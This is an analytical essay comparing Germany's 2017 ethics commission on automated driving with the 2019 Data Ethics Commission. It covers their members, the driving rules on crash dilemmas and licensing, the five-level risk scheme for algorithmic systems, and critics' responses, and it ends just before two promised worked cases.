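# Germany's ethics commission on automated driving and the Data Ethics Commission that followed it

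## How the two commissions were set up and worked

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (the driving commission) was a panel of fourteen experts that advised the German government in 2016 and 2017. Alexander Dobrindt, then federal transport minister, appointed it to write ethical guidelines for vehicles that steer, brake and change lanes without a human driver, and it presented 20 rules in June 2017. The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission) was slightly larger and covered a far wider subject. The federal government set it up on 18 July 2018 to advise on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence, and on 23 October 2019 it delivered the Opinion, a report with 75 recommendations. Neither panel could make law, and ministers and parliament were free to accept or reject the advice.

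Only about a year separates the two commissions, and both dealt with software whose decisions can injure people or put them at a disadvantage. The contents of the two reports are the main evidence for whether the commissions formed a single project that began with cars and then broadened, but it also matters who asked for the advice, what they asked, and who served on each commission.

### One minister's commission

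Dobrindt asked the members to work out "the necessary ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving", according to their report, which the federal government later sent to parliament with a plan of action (Bundesregierung, 2017). Public interest was narrower. When the panel first met in Berlin on 30 September 2016, the Science Media Center told journalists in *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2016) that the panel's aims included clarifying how an automated vehicle should behave in an accident and perhaps deriving guidelines for programmers. Armin Grunwald, a member who heads the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, agreed in ITAS's *Ethics committee on automated driving* (2016) that such borderline cases belonged on the agenda. But from the start he also wanted the panel to look at ordinary traffic, which kills thousands of people in Germany every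 year. In his view, automated driving would have to do better than that to be legitimate. The commission later made a similar requirement its condition for licensing.

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission on automated driving. Its other members included lawyers such as Kay Nehm, a former chief federal prosecutor, as well as philosophers, software experts, a Catholic auxiliary bishop and the president of the motorists' club ADAC. Two members came from companies that would build the vehicles: Renata Jungo Brüngger, the Daimler board member for integrity and legal affairs, and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen. Klaus Müller, head of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), represented consumers. No association of pedestrians or cyclists had a seat, although the rules had to address the risks that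 cars pose to people outside them.

Five working groups handled the questions. Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer, led the group on unavoidable harm, which covered the crash scenarios that had caught the public's attention. Dirk Heckmann, a professor of public and internet law, led the group on the availability, security and economic use of data. Grunwald's group covered the interaction of human and machine. Henning Kagermann, president of the engineering academy acatech, led the group on how far responsibility for software and infrastructure extends. The philosopher Matthias Lutz-Bachmann led a group that looked beyond road traffic, at automated driving in the context of other networked technologies, which was the topic closest to the later commission's subject.

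The full commission met five times at the transport ministry in Berlin. In a separate session in January 2017, it questioned nine speakers. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke about dilemmas, officials spoke about data protection and IT security, and a manager from the car industry association VDA spoke about how people and machines interact. Two ethicists, Peter Dabrock and Dieter Birnbacher, reported on new technologies in other areas of life. On another day, the members rode in test vehicles from several manufacturers. The commission's subject was fully automated and driverless vehicles, which were not yet available.

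On 20 June 2017, less than nine months after the commission first met, Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented its report, as acatech reported in *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The report has about thirty pages, with four pages of rules followed by a longer chapter of discussion and open questions.

### A commission for the whole government

The Data Ethics Commission originated in two sentences of the March 2018 coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats, the Bundesregierung's *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018). The parties promised a commission that would take one year to propose a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, AI and digital innovation. They hoped that answers on data ethics would speed up digital development and resolve social conflicts over data. The ministries of the interior and of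 justice, which took the lead, put forward key questions in June under three headings (algorithmic forecasts and decisions, artificial intelligence, and data). The government appointed 16 members in July.

The Data Ethics Commission replaced the three headings with two, data and algorithmic systems. "Algorithmic system" was its broad term for software that informs, shapes or makes decisions. The commission explained in the Opinion's summary that AI is only one variant of such a system and raises many of the same ethical and legal questions as the others. The change made an already large field larger, since algorithmic systems include both self-driving cars and the software in vending machines.

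Christiane Wendehorst, a professor of civil law in Vienna, and Christiane Woopen, a professor of medical ethics in Cologne, led the Data Ethics Commission as co-spokespersons. Thirteen members served in a personal capacity. Three seats belonged to institutions, which could send different people as needed: the consumer federation vzbv, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) and the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection. Ulrich Kelber took over the data protection seat from Andrea Voßhoff when he became commissioner in January 2019. No car manufacturer had a seat, though the BDI represents industry as a whole.

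Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and the data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, was a member of the Data Ethics Commission and described its work in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020). Lawyers were the largest group, she wrote, and few members had a solid training in ethics, despite the commission's name. She thought this fit the mandate, which asked for recommendations and options for regulation. But she thought the small number of members from information technology mattered, because the disciplines use the same words for different things, which leads to misunderstandings. In *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, the Science Media Center's collection of reactions, an outside researcher called the report very successful but regretted its legal emphasis and the limited input from computer science.

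From September 2018 the members, who received no fee, met every month for at least two days, behind closed doors, usually at one of the two ministries. They agreed quickly on general principles but, by Hansen's account, disagreed as soon as they looked at the details. For that phase they used concrete scenarios, or use cases. Hansen (2019), in *Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission*, added that they divided the use cases among working groups partly so that every member would take an active part. They also heard outside experts and held two public events, a conference in February 2019 on self-determination in the age of AI and a round table in May. In July they went through the draft recommendations at a retreat of several days.

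The timetable was very tight for the questions the government had asked. Kelber (2019), in *Alle meine Daten*, said that they would have kept a commission busy for five to ten years. He recalled pleas both for free medical research and for the protection of patients' data, sessions that ran late into the evening towards the end, and members who were generally ready to compromise. The members adopted the recommendations by consensus. The Opinion runs to 240 pages. About half of its recommendations concern data. The rest concern algorithmic systems and include a proposal for five levels of regulation according to potential harm.

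The driving commission had five plenary meetings to cover one technology, while the Data Ethics Commission had roughly two dozen days, possibly more, to cover nearly all data and software. Di Fabio's panel could therefore address its rules to the people who build, program and license cars, whereas the later panel mostly described laws and institutions that others would have to design. Hansen stressed that readers should not expect draft statutes or technical specifications in the Opinion.

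### Whether the word "successor" fits

The coalition agreement promised the Data Ethics Commission in a passage on data. In other passages, on digital mobility and transport, it promised a legal framework for autonomous driving, the legal basis for driverless vehicles by the end of the parliamentary term, and a review of liability for autonomous systems such as cars and robots. None of these passages mentioned the driving commission, which had reported on this subject nine months before the agreement, so they made no formal link between the two commissions.

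Three documents on the Data Ethics Commission's appointment likewise do not present the driving commission as a model or predecessor. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's page on the commission's mission and members, *Data Ethics Commission*, traces the body to the coalition agreement and does not mention the earlier panel. The ministers and spokespersons do not refer to it in the ministry's press release on the first meeting, *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* (2018). When members of parliament asked what the new commission would do about AI, the government again pointed to the coalition agreement, in an answer printed by the Deutscher Bundestag.

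This silence is weak evidence of what officials had in mind, since they may well have remembered the 2017 report as a success and wanted another. The federal government's action plan of August 2017 is more direct evidence, because it set out who should continue the driving commission's work. The government promised to keep examining accidents in which harm is unavoidable and to prepare for a public institution that would accompany the process. It also planned to give a catalogue of driving scenarios to a neutral body, still to be chosen, which would draw up generally valid requirements. Neither task was among the three topics that different ministries gave the Data Ethics Commission a year later. Formally, then, the later commission was not a successor, and the appointment papers show only that it came afterwards.

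Two people, Heckmann and Müller, sat on both commissions. Heckmann is the stronger link, because he led the driving commission's group on data and then joined a commission with data as half its subject. Neither Di Fabio nor the other four group leaders joined the Data Ethics Commission. Müller had led no group in the driving commission, and in the later one he filled the seat of the consumer federation (vzbv), which could have sent someone else. His membership of both is as much a sign that German governments want the vzbv represented as a sign of continuity between the two reports. Because all 16 members of the Data Ethics Commission adopted its recommendations together, its Opinion doesn't show which ideas, if any, Heckmann or Müller brought from the earlier work.

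### Keber's case against such panels, and for them

Tobias Keber, a media lawyer, discusses the two commissions together in his introduction to Brink, Grimm and colleagues' *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (2024). He sees them as part of a fashion in the late 2010s for companies, associations and governments to turn to ethics to deal with conflicts over technology. By 2020 the organisation AlgorithmWatch had counted 167 sets of ethical guidelines, most of them on AI alone. Keber grants that many company guidelines are for show, but he is more interested in the panels that advise governments, and he finds much wrong with them.

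His main complaint is that nobody coordinates the panels, so their results do not fit together, especially between the national and European levels. The panels start from different ideas of what the technology is and how law relates to ethics, and some describe while others prescribe. Many work in private. He also doubts whether their habit of deciding by consensus suits deep ethical reflection, particularly where technology is in dispute. Members of parliament had made the first point more bluntly while the Data Ethics Commission was at work. In a question to the government, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, they called the government's digital strategy an impenetrable tangle of commissions, councils and departments.

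The panels' advice binds no one, but Keber still thinks it matters whether one panel's advice agrees with another's. In Keber's view, when a government appoints experts with much publicity and they publish concrete, fully argued recommendations, these act as guard rails in the political debate. That seems right, and it means that the panels serve a purpose and that their defects matter.

The criticisms apply only partly to these two commissions. Both met mostly in private. The driving commission's three-page account of its procedure lists the speakers and their topics but does not explain how members settled their differences, though the chapter on open questions partly makes up for this. Hansen's experience gives some support to Keber's criticism of consensus, because if people agree quickly on abstractions but differ on details, a rule of unanimity may push a text back towards the abstract.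 Hansen herself did not draw that conclusion, and she praised the members' willingness to listen to one another. Keber also complains that most panels do not state their view of technology and of law and ethics. This does not apply to the Opinion, which includes a chapter on technical foundations and states outright that ethical principles cannot replace regulation.

As a remedy, Keber proposes minimum standards for all such bodies, which he calls "Digital Ethics by Process". They would cover who may sit on a panel, with limits on experts close to politics, the state or business, and how the panel works, documents its decisions and connects to other panels. His example of good practice is Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which published its recommendations on online targeting with an account of how it had reached them. A strict limit on members close to business or the state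 would have affected both German commissions. The earlier one included Daimler and Volkswagen executives, and the later one included the president of the BDI and an official of the European Commission. Keber thinks ethics panels are a useful tool if they meet such standards.

He also sees the 2020s turning from ethics to law. Governments and parliaments still asked for ethical advice, however. In October 2020 the president of the Bundestag requested a study of relations between humans and machines from the German Ethics Council, a standing advisory body that Dabrock chaired when he spoke to the driving commission in January 2017. The council's study, *Humans and Machines* (2023), took almost two and a half years, about twice as long as the Data Ethics Commission had needed. The council examined AI in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, but left out road traffic.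 It asked whether people who hand tasks to machines gain or lose authorship of their own actions, and chose not to focus on the law.

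## The driving commission's conditions for allowing automated vehicles

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the English edition of the driving commission's report for the transport ministry (BMVI), concentrates on the top two levels of the car industry's automation scale. At level 4, the driver can hand over all the driving in defined conditions, such as a certain type of road, speed range and weather. At level 5, the vehicle drives itself on all roads, at all speeds and in all surroundings. The commission admitted that it was assuming abilities that cars lacked, above all reliably predicting what each possible crash would do to the people involved.

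The rules are easier to follow as a sequence of tests than in their numbered order. First, authorities may license a system only if it is expected to reduce harm. Second, the system must respect certain limits, however much harm could be prevented by breaking them. Finally, the companies that make and run the system have duties for as long as it is on the road.

### Less harm than human drivers

Under rule 2, an authority may license an automated system only if the system is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks. In rule 3, the commission accepted the risks that technology cannot remove, provided this balance is positive. Its members noted that electronic lifts had also once frightened people but are now among the safest means of transport, despite occasional faults. Rule 3 also makes the state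 responsible for the safety of automated systems on public roads and requires official licensing and monitoring.

The commission knew its test was incomplete. It wrote that automated driving had to be statistically safer than human driving, but asked how much safer society would want it to be and which methods would give reliable confidence in the figures. It answered neither question and did not specify which human drivers should serve as the benchmark. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, experienced person.

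A positive balance permits automated driving without making it compulsory. Under rule 6, introducing the technology may even be an ethical duty if it prevents harm, but a law forcing people to use it would be questionable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, said engineers had told the members that human intervention makes driving less safe. He still insisted that people must be able to switch the automation off. The day after the report came out, the criminal lawyer Reinhard Merkel asked at the German Ethics Council's annual conference whether letting humans drive becomes negligent once machines clearly drive better. His question is recorded in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017). The commission had not addressed this point of criminal law,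 but it had ruled that greater safety alone does not justify compulsion.

### Limits that no net benefit overrides

Under rule 5, engineers must use every technical means to keep a car out of situations where all its options cause harm. They can improve sensors and brakes, warn people at risk, or confine the car to traffic it can handle. The car should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The limits in rules 7 and 9 matter when these measures have failed and a crash is unavoidable.

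Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. The members recognized that even this simple ranking could lead to bad outcomes. A car that hits a road tanker may cause an oil spill, and one that damages a large city's power supply may endanger many people. The members kept the ranking because engineers could implement it and it would help in most cases. Protecting highly developed animals takes priority over preventing ordinary property damage.

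Rule 9 prohibits software from choosing among people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, which would mean treating one person's death as acceptable because it saves others. People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Under the same rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". This is hard at first to reconcile with the ban on offsetting, and the commission's members also had trouble with it.

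The commission banned sacrificing uninvolved people but rejected any duty for passengers to die for others. Lütge applied this to a car that suddenly meets a child on a narrow mountain road, concluding that the programmer may not send the driver over the edge, so the car can only brake as hard as possible. But the commission did not define who counts as uninvolved. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück raised this problem in the Medical Xpress article *Self-driving cars may soon be able to make moral and ethical decisions* (2017). On their reading, a child who runs into the road has helped to create the risk and would have a weaker claim to protection than an adult on the pavement. They doubted that most people would agree.

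### Why the commission would not program true dilemmas

The commission defined a dilemma as a situation in which a car must bring about one of two evils that nobody can weigh against each other. In its example, a car is on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver would decide on the spot whether to accept death by going over the cliff or risk killing the children. With an automated car, a programmer would have made that decision long before, without knowing the situation. The members objected even where the programmer's decision was ethically correct, because someone else would be deciding about the driver's life. They also feared a state that prescribed the correct decision for everyone.

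Rule 8 adds an argument from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court that knows the circumstances may decide that the driver is not culpable. The court makes that judgment afterwards, about one person who acted under extreme pressure. A programmer is under no such pressure, and the commission saw no way to turn the court's judgment into a general instruction for future cases.

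The Osnabrück researchers had evidence that seemed to contradict this. Their participants drove through a foggy suburb in virtual reality and had to choose which of several people, animals or objects to spare. A simple model that assigned a single "value of life" to each person, animal or object explained the choices well. According to Medical Xpress, the finding undermined the commission's assumption that nobody can model human moral behaviour. It does weaken the statement in rule 8 that such decisions resist standardisation, but it does not answer the main objection, because a model of what people do in a crash does not establish what a manufacturer may do to them. Peter König, a senior author of the study, acknowledged that society still had to decide whether machines should follow moral values at all and, if so, whether they should copy humans.

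### The hijacked aircraft and the point of disagreement

The legal background to the ban on offsetting is a case about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after an armed man in a hijacked plane threatened Frankfurt's banking district in 2003, the German parliament allowed the armed forces to shoot down aircraft that attackers meant to use as weapons. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. The court held that the federation had no power to pass it, and that the provision violated the right to life and human dignity because the state would kill innocent passengers as a means to save others and so treat them as "mere objects".

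The judges held that it made no difference if the passengers were doomed anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. They added that ministers on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening on board. They had no objection on grounds of dignity to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers. They did not decide how criminal law should treat an order to shoot that someone gave anyway. Rule 8 relies on a similar distinction, that the legislature may not authorise the act in advance even if a court might later excuse an individual for it.

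The driving commission noted that the judgment was controversial among lawyers and philosophers but told lawmakers to observe it. It said cars might be different because the passengers on a hijacked plane are particular people, whereas nobody knows whom a future car crash will hit when the engineers write the software. Programming to minimise the number of victims could therefore be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Even the eventual victims would then have had an interest in such programming beforehand. The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for everyone.

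The commission called any killing by an automated vehicle wrong without exception, and refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought a different answer might be right when several people are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many of them as possible. The distinction seems to be between turning a danger on someone who was safe and limiting a danger that already threatens everyone concerned. The members could not fully agree on the second case and asked for further research.

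Lütge made the outcome sound more settled. In the TUM interview, he said the members had debated numbers of victims at length but concluded that reducing casualties was justifiable. He also wanted software to consider the severity of injuries, so that a car would not kill one person to avoid grazing several. The German government was more cautious in its summary for parliament, accepting only that programming cars to reduce casualties might be possible under narrow conditions.

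### A worked example of equal risk

The equal-risk condition is separate from the licensing test, so a system can meet one and fail the other. Suppose human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year, and three automated systems would each reduce the total to 70. All the figures in this example are invented, and it assumes that people walk and drive as much as before.

| Invented deaths per year | People in vehicles | Pedestrians | Total |
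|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| System A | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| System B | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| System C | 56 | 14 | 70 |

If the authority counts only deaths, all three systems have a positive balance of risks. But suppose System A gets its result from software that steers towards the smaller number of people when a crash is unavoidable. Cars often carry several people and many pedestrians walk alone, so the car often hits the pedestrian. Pedestrian deaths rise by half, and someone who mostly walks would have had no reason to agree to the software beforehand. System A therefore passes the overall comparison but fails the condition for casualty-minimising programming. Its maker would have to remove that part of the software, and the authority would then have to compare the system with human drivers again.

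System C lowers both groups' deaths by 30 per cent and meets the condition, as far as group averages can show. System B is harder to judge because it lowers deaths by 35 per cent among people in vehicles but only 10 per cent among pedestrians. The words "in equal measure" seem to exclude it, but it satisfies the commission's reason for including them, which is that the software should be in everyone's interest beforehand. The report does not resolve this conflict.

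The condition would not apply if System A killed more pedestrians merely because its cameras recognised them badly, since nobody would have programmed a choice between victims. Pedestrians would then depend mainly on rule 5 for protection, and that rule sets a goal for designers but no maximum level of risk.

Merkel thought the commission had been too tentative about minimising casualties. In his lectures he tells students of a signalman who can save ten railway workers by diverting a runaway engine onto a track where it would cut off a sleeping man's legs. Merkel argued that the signalman must not do it, because the sleeping man has no duty to give up his legs. But someone who programs a car months in advance creates only a small, remote risk to people whom nobody can name, and the law already permits such risks. Statisticians can estimate before a summer weekend how many people will die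 on the motorways. The state still allows the traffic, although it would have to stop it if the name of even one victim were known in advance.

In the Deutscher Ethikrat transcript, Merkel says that the victims of such a permitted risk must be unknown and that the risk must be very small. Neither condition concerns who bears the risk, so System A could meet both. The commission's extra condition does protect the pedestrians here, and its caution seems better founded than Merkel allowed. Joachim Damasky of the car industry association VDA, however, called Merkel's guideline practically ideal for engineers. He added that he had driven 1.4 million kilometres without facing such a dilemma, and that the industry was extending its accident database to find out how often they occur.

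### Duties that continue after licensing

Many of the remaining rules would also make sense for other kinds of software. Rule 10 moves responsibility from the motorist to the companies that make and operate the system, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Rule 11 applies the principles of product liability and obliges these companies to keep improving their systems, including those they have already delivered. They would not be liable for every death. The commission compared the systems to airbags. A death from a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer does not have to pay if it did everything reasonable to prevent it. Merkel worried that so many companies may contribute to an accident that a court can hold nobody criminally responsible. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victims but would not establish who was criminally responsible.

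Rule 12 requires public guidance on how companies program and use automated vehicles, with review by a suitable independent body. In rule 8, the commission also proposed a public agency to learn systematically from accidents.

Investigators must know whether the human or the machine was driving to determine who was responsible for an accident. Rule 16 therefore requires a clear division of control between the two at every moment, and a stored record of it. Lütge wanted a black box for every journey. Sudden handovers are dangerous because a person who has not been driving needs several seconds to grasp the situation, as Merkel reported from a new study at Berkeley. Rule 17 requires designers to make emergency handovers almost unnecessary, and rule 19 requires that the car be able to reach a safe condition without human help.

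These records also show where people go and how they drive. Under rule 15, vehicle owners and users decide whether to pass on their data, and the choice counts as voluntary only if they have a serious alternative. The commission wanted action early, before companies' access to the data became an accepted fact, as it had with search engines and social networks. The commission also wanted new cars to come with settings that block the collection of data not needed for safety. In rule 13, the members called it ethically questionable to network all vehicles completely and control them centrally unless total surveillance and manipulation of the controls could be safely ruled out. They did not think more convenience and safety could justify such a loss of freedom.

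This leaves a conflict with rule 11, because a manufacturer that must observe and update its cars needs access to them long after the sale. A car may also collect data about passers-by, who have not chosen its settings. The members recognised both problems but offered few details on how to solve them.

Rule 18 limits systems that go on learning in use. Engineers finish training an ordinary learning system during development and can then test it, but a self-learning system keeps changing. Two cars that were identical at the factory would gradually differ, so testing one would reveal less about the other. The commission would allow such systems only if they made driving safer, met the safety requirements and did not undermine the other rules. Until then it wanted them kept away from safety-critical functions, but would let them adapt to a driver's habits. The catalogue of driving scenarios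 that the government promised in August 2017 came from this rule, which also mentions possible acceptance tests.

### Goals without a way to reach them

Experts' first reactions were mostly positive. In the Science Media Center's *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center called the report a very good framework for debate, though one that could not give final answers so early in the technology's development. The computer scientist Raúl Rojas welcomed its support for product liability and noted that it still had to be secured in law. Julian Nida-Rümelin, who had spoken to the commission about dilemmas, was pleased with the general direction. But he found it irritating that the government had sent its bill on automated driving to parliament before the commission gave its advice.

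Hermann Winner, a professor of automotive engineering in Darmstadt, was more critical. He said that programmers could take hardly any concrete instructions from the report, and gave rule 8 as an example. In his view, many other rules described abstract goals that other groups had already set out and that would take much more work to reach. He also thought that different experts should have covered the subjects of rules 15 to 20, which include data, handovers and self-learning systems.

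Winner's objection is more damaging to rule 2, which requires a measurable comparison but gives no threshold or method, than to rule 8, where the commission deliberately gave no instruction and explained why. Rule 7 is less open to it than rule 2, because a programmer can at least begin to implement a ranking of people over property. Winner also pointed out that only analysis after an accident can show whether software has disadvantaged some groups of victims. If so, no authority could fully check the condition of equal risk before licensing a car, because it would need accident data from the road. Winner agreed with the commission that Germany should have a public body to investigate such accidents.

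## The five levels of 2019 and what they took from the driving rules

The driving commission set a condition for licensing but no method for measuring it. The Data Ethics Commission had a wider subject, ranging from vending machines to credit scores and news feeds, and most software needs no licence. Its Opinion therefore contains a procedure for deciding how closely the state should control a given system. The procedure rates each system by its criticality, meaning its potential for harm. Under the principle of risk-adapted regulation, the greater that potential, the stricter the rules.

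### From the software's role to a level of control

According to the Data Ethics Commission's executive summary, whoever assesses a system has to consider the program, its training data, the people involved, the setting in which the software runs and any later corrections. The same program may therefore be harmless in one setting and critical in another.

The assessor then asks how much of the decision the software makes. A decision is algorithm-based if a human makes it using calculated information. It is algorithm-driven if the software's output influences the human so strongly that it restricts their real ability to decide. It is algorithm-determined if consequences follow automatically, with no human decision in the individual case. A loan officer who reads a credit score alongside an applicant's payslips makes an algorithm-based decision. If the officer has two minutes per case and must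 justify every departure from the score, the decision is probably algorithm-driven. If the bank's website refuses the loan automatically, the decision is algorithm-determined.

These categories do not settle how strict the rules should be. The commission thought that software that only informs or shapes a human decision could have almost as much influence in practice as a fully automated system. It wanted extra protection in those cases too, and it wanted a more flexible rule to replace the GDPR's ban in principle on certain automated decisions.

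The next factors are the severity and the likelihood of harm. Severity depends on which rights are at stake (life and physical integrity, privacy, freedom from discrimination), how badly the harm affects each person, how many people it affects and how it affects society as a whole. The commission said that harm to society can exceed the sum of the harm to individuals. Likelihood depends on the software's role, the complexity of the decision, its effects and whether anyone can reverse them. The commission listed reversibility under likelihood, though it seems to belong under severity. Severity and likelihood may also depend on whether a public authority or a company runs the system, and on the company's market power.

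The result is one of five levels. Each level from 2 to 4 adds to the measures of the one below it.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Published risk assessment, transparency, disclosure to supervisors, checks on systems in use |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also ex-ante approval, a check by a public authority before use |
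| 4 | Serious | Also continuous oversight through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

The commission's wording is more cautious than the table. Licensing "may be justified" at Level 3, and at Level 4 the duties "may extend" to publishing the factors in a calculation, their weights, the data and the decision model. The commission was firmer about the risk assessment, which should cover error rates for particular groups of people as well as overall accuracy. It considered software in public authorities particularly sensitive, so authorities would always have to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. Courts could use algorithmic systems only for peripheral tasks.

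The commission did not explain how to turn severity and likelihood into a level. It gave no weights or cut-off points and asked the legislator to write the assessment scheme. Two careful assessors could therefore easily disagree about whether a potential for harm is "significant" or "serious", a distinction that determines whether an authority may monitor the system continuously.

### A European regulation with sector rules beneath it

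The commission wanted the EU to enact the scheme as a regulation on algorithmic systems, which it abbreviated as EU-ASR. This would be a horizontal law, applying across all sectors, with general rules on which systems are admissible, how companies must design them, what affected people may find out and who supervises. More specific EU and national laws would adapt the rules to each sector, again according to criticality. The regulation would also cover cases that the GDPR does not, because software can injure people or damage their property without processing any personal data.

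Supervision would mostly stay with the authorities that already know each sector. A new national centre of competence would support them with technical and regulatory expertise. The commission also considered a code of conduct that operators would have to sign up to. It wanted competitors and consumer associations to be able to sue without waiting for an authority to act.

Under this division of labour, the transport authorities would presumably remain in charge of cars, and a sector law would set detailed requirements for driving. The 20 rules of 2017 could have supplied much of that law's content. In that sense the two reports complement each other, although the later commission did not describe them that way.

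### Where the duties begin

On the day the Opinion appeared, Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, issued a press release warning against a mania for regulation and saying the proposals on algorithms went too far (Bitkom 2019). Its detailed reply, *Stellungnahme zum Abschlussbericht der DEK* (2020), accuses the commission of treating algorithms as risky in themselves and neglecting their benefits. Bitkom argued that Germany would not build trust in digital technology if even the algorithm in a drinks machine was said to have a potential for harm.

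The drinks machine is a poor example, because the commission had used it to illustrate Level 1, where systems need no special oversight and have to meet only the general quality requirements for any product. Bitkom welcomed how much room the model leaves for systems with little or no potential for harm. Its better point is that if the standard example of a harmless system is a drinks machine, a company with a slightly riskier system cannot tell how much risk is allowed before the duties begin.

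The Opinion's example for Level 2 is an online shop that changes its prices with supply and demand but does not tailor them to individual customers. The commission thought the potential for harm was usually low but still above the threshold, since such pricing can hide discrimination. Bitkom called this excessive. The recommendations differ on what the shop would have to do. Recommendation 40 lists a published risk assessment as one of several possible instruments for Level 2, while Recommendations 45 and 49 call for mandatory labelling and a published risk assessment from Level 2 upwards. On the stricter reading, every shop with such software would have to assess it and publish the result. Bitkom warned that small firms and start-ups would bear relatively higher costs than large companies, and at this level the warning is convincing.

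Other parts of Bitkom's reply are weaker. It complained that the commission seemed to ignore how likely harm is, but the summary defines criticality by both likelihood and severity. The names of the levels refer only to the potential for harm, which may explain the misreading. Bitkom was right, however, that nobody could apply those names as they stood. It asked who would carry out the assessment, and what would happen if a company developed software for one purpose and later combined it with other programs for another.

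Bitkom would have preferred three groups of uses. The law would expressly permit uncritical uses and prohibit critical ones, ideally with a date for reviewing the ban. It would allow everything in between if the operator took adequate technical and organisational precautions. If a company followed a code of conduct for its sector, the law would treat its uses like uncritical ones. This is also a graded model with a ban at the top. The dispute was mainly about where the thresholds should be, how far companies should regulate themselves, and whether one law should cover all sectors, an idea Bitkom rejected.

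### What the two reports have in common

The driving commission's rules, published by the BMVI, and the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations overlap in seven areas.

| Area | Driving commission, 2017 | Data Ethics Commission, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required, with a positive balance of risks as the condition | Possible at Levels 3 and 4 |
| Logging | Record of whether the human or the machine was driving | Records of data and models; logs of software that may cause lasting harm |
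| Non-discrimination | No choice among victims by personal features | Less bias; possible extension of anti-discrimination law |
| Accountability | Moves from the driver to makers, operators and public bodies | Clear allocation; no legal personality for machines |
| Security | Attacks must not do enough harm to destroy trust in road traffic | Protection in proportion to risk |
| Data control | Owners and users decide on a voluntary basis | Rights over data, but no ownership of data |
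| Surveillance | No full central control of traffic unless total surveillance is ruled out | Measures against total surveillance |

The two commissions' reports match most closely on data control. Rule 15 makes consent depend on a serious alternative, and recommendation 6 likewise calls for reasonable alternatives for consumers who do not want to release their data for commercial use, such as a paid version of the service. Both commissions also wanted manufacturers to supply products with privacy-friendly settings. Heckmann, who sat on both, could have brought these ideas from the first to the second. But both commissions may have taken the idea of privacy-friendly settings from the GDPR's principle of privacy by default, which the EU had adopted before the driving commission first met.

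The resemblance is looser in other rows. A car's record is meant to settle who was responsible for an accident, whereas the records the Data Ethics Commission wanted would let a supervisor examine where the data came from and what goal the developers had optimised the model for. On discrimination, the later commission addressed statistical patterns in everyday decisions rather than the choice of crash victims, and it wanted to extend protection to groups whose shared feature is not yet covered by law.

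None of the 75 recommendations deals with unavoidable crashes, the ban on offsetting victims or the priority of people over property, which were among the most distinctive subjects of the driving rules. The special limits on self-learning systems are also absent. The later panel graded software by its potential for harm, whatever technique it used, and advised against confining the review of liability law to machine learning or AI.

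### The human driver as a benchmark

The most important difference is that Rule 2 compares a machine with the humans it would replace, while criticality measures the harm a system could do. Human performance is not among the factors the commission listed for criticality. An automated car that halved road deaths would have a strongly positive balance of risks, but it would still be highly critical because its errors can kill.

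The Data Ethics Commission could not simply adopt the older test. Road deaths can be counted and compared with the record of human drivers, but the commission also wanted to protect privacy, self-determination and democratic debate, which have no comparable statistics. Some software also does things that people never did, such as sorting the news separately for each of millions of users.

Many systems do replace a human, however, and for these Bitkom demanded almost exactly what the driving commission had required. It argued that anyone who discusses the harm an algorithm can do must also consider how people would decide without it, how often they would be wrong and what harm they would cause. Algorithms often expose existing discrimination, which people can then reduce. This is the strongest part of Bitkom's criticism, because a regulator who looks only at the machine's errors may delay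 a system that would have treated people better than humans do.

The comparison with humans remains only in the recommendations on liability. Under recommendation 74, a company that uses autonomous technology as it would use an employee would be liable for it as it would be for the employee. The commission's example is a bank that uses a system to check its customers' creditworthiness. The bank should be liable to them to at least the same extent as if a human had done the checking. The comparison determines who is liable after something has gone wrong. It does not determine whether the bank may use the system, and it does not require the system to make fewer mistakes than the employee.

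The two tests can work together, because one helps decide whether to admit a system and the other helps decide how closely to check it. An authority that licenses Level 3 systems needs a standard for approving or rejecting them, which the commission left to later rules in its recommendations. A positive balance of risks would be an obvious candidate for tasks that humans already perform.

### A car and a credit check

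Two invented cases show how the procedure might work. The classifications are illustrations and do not come from the Opinion.

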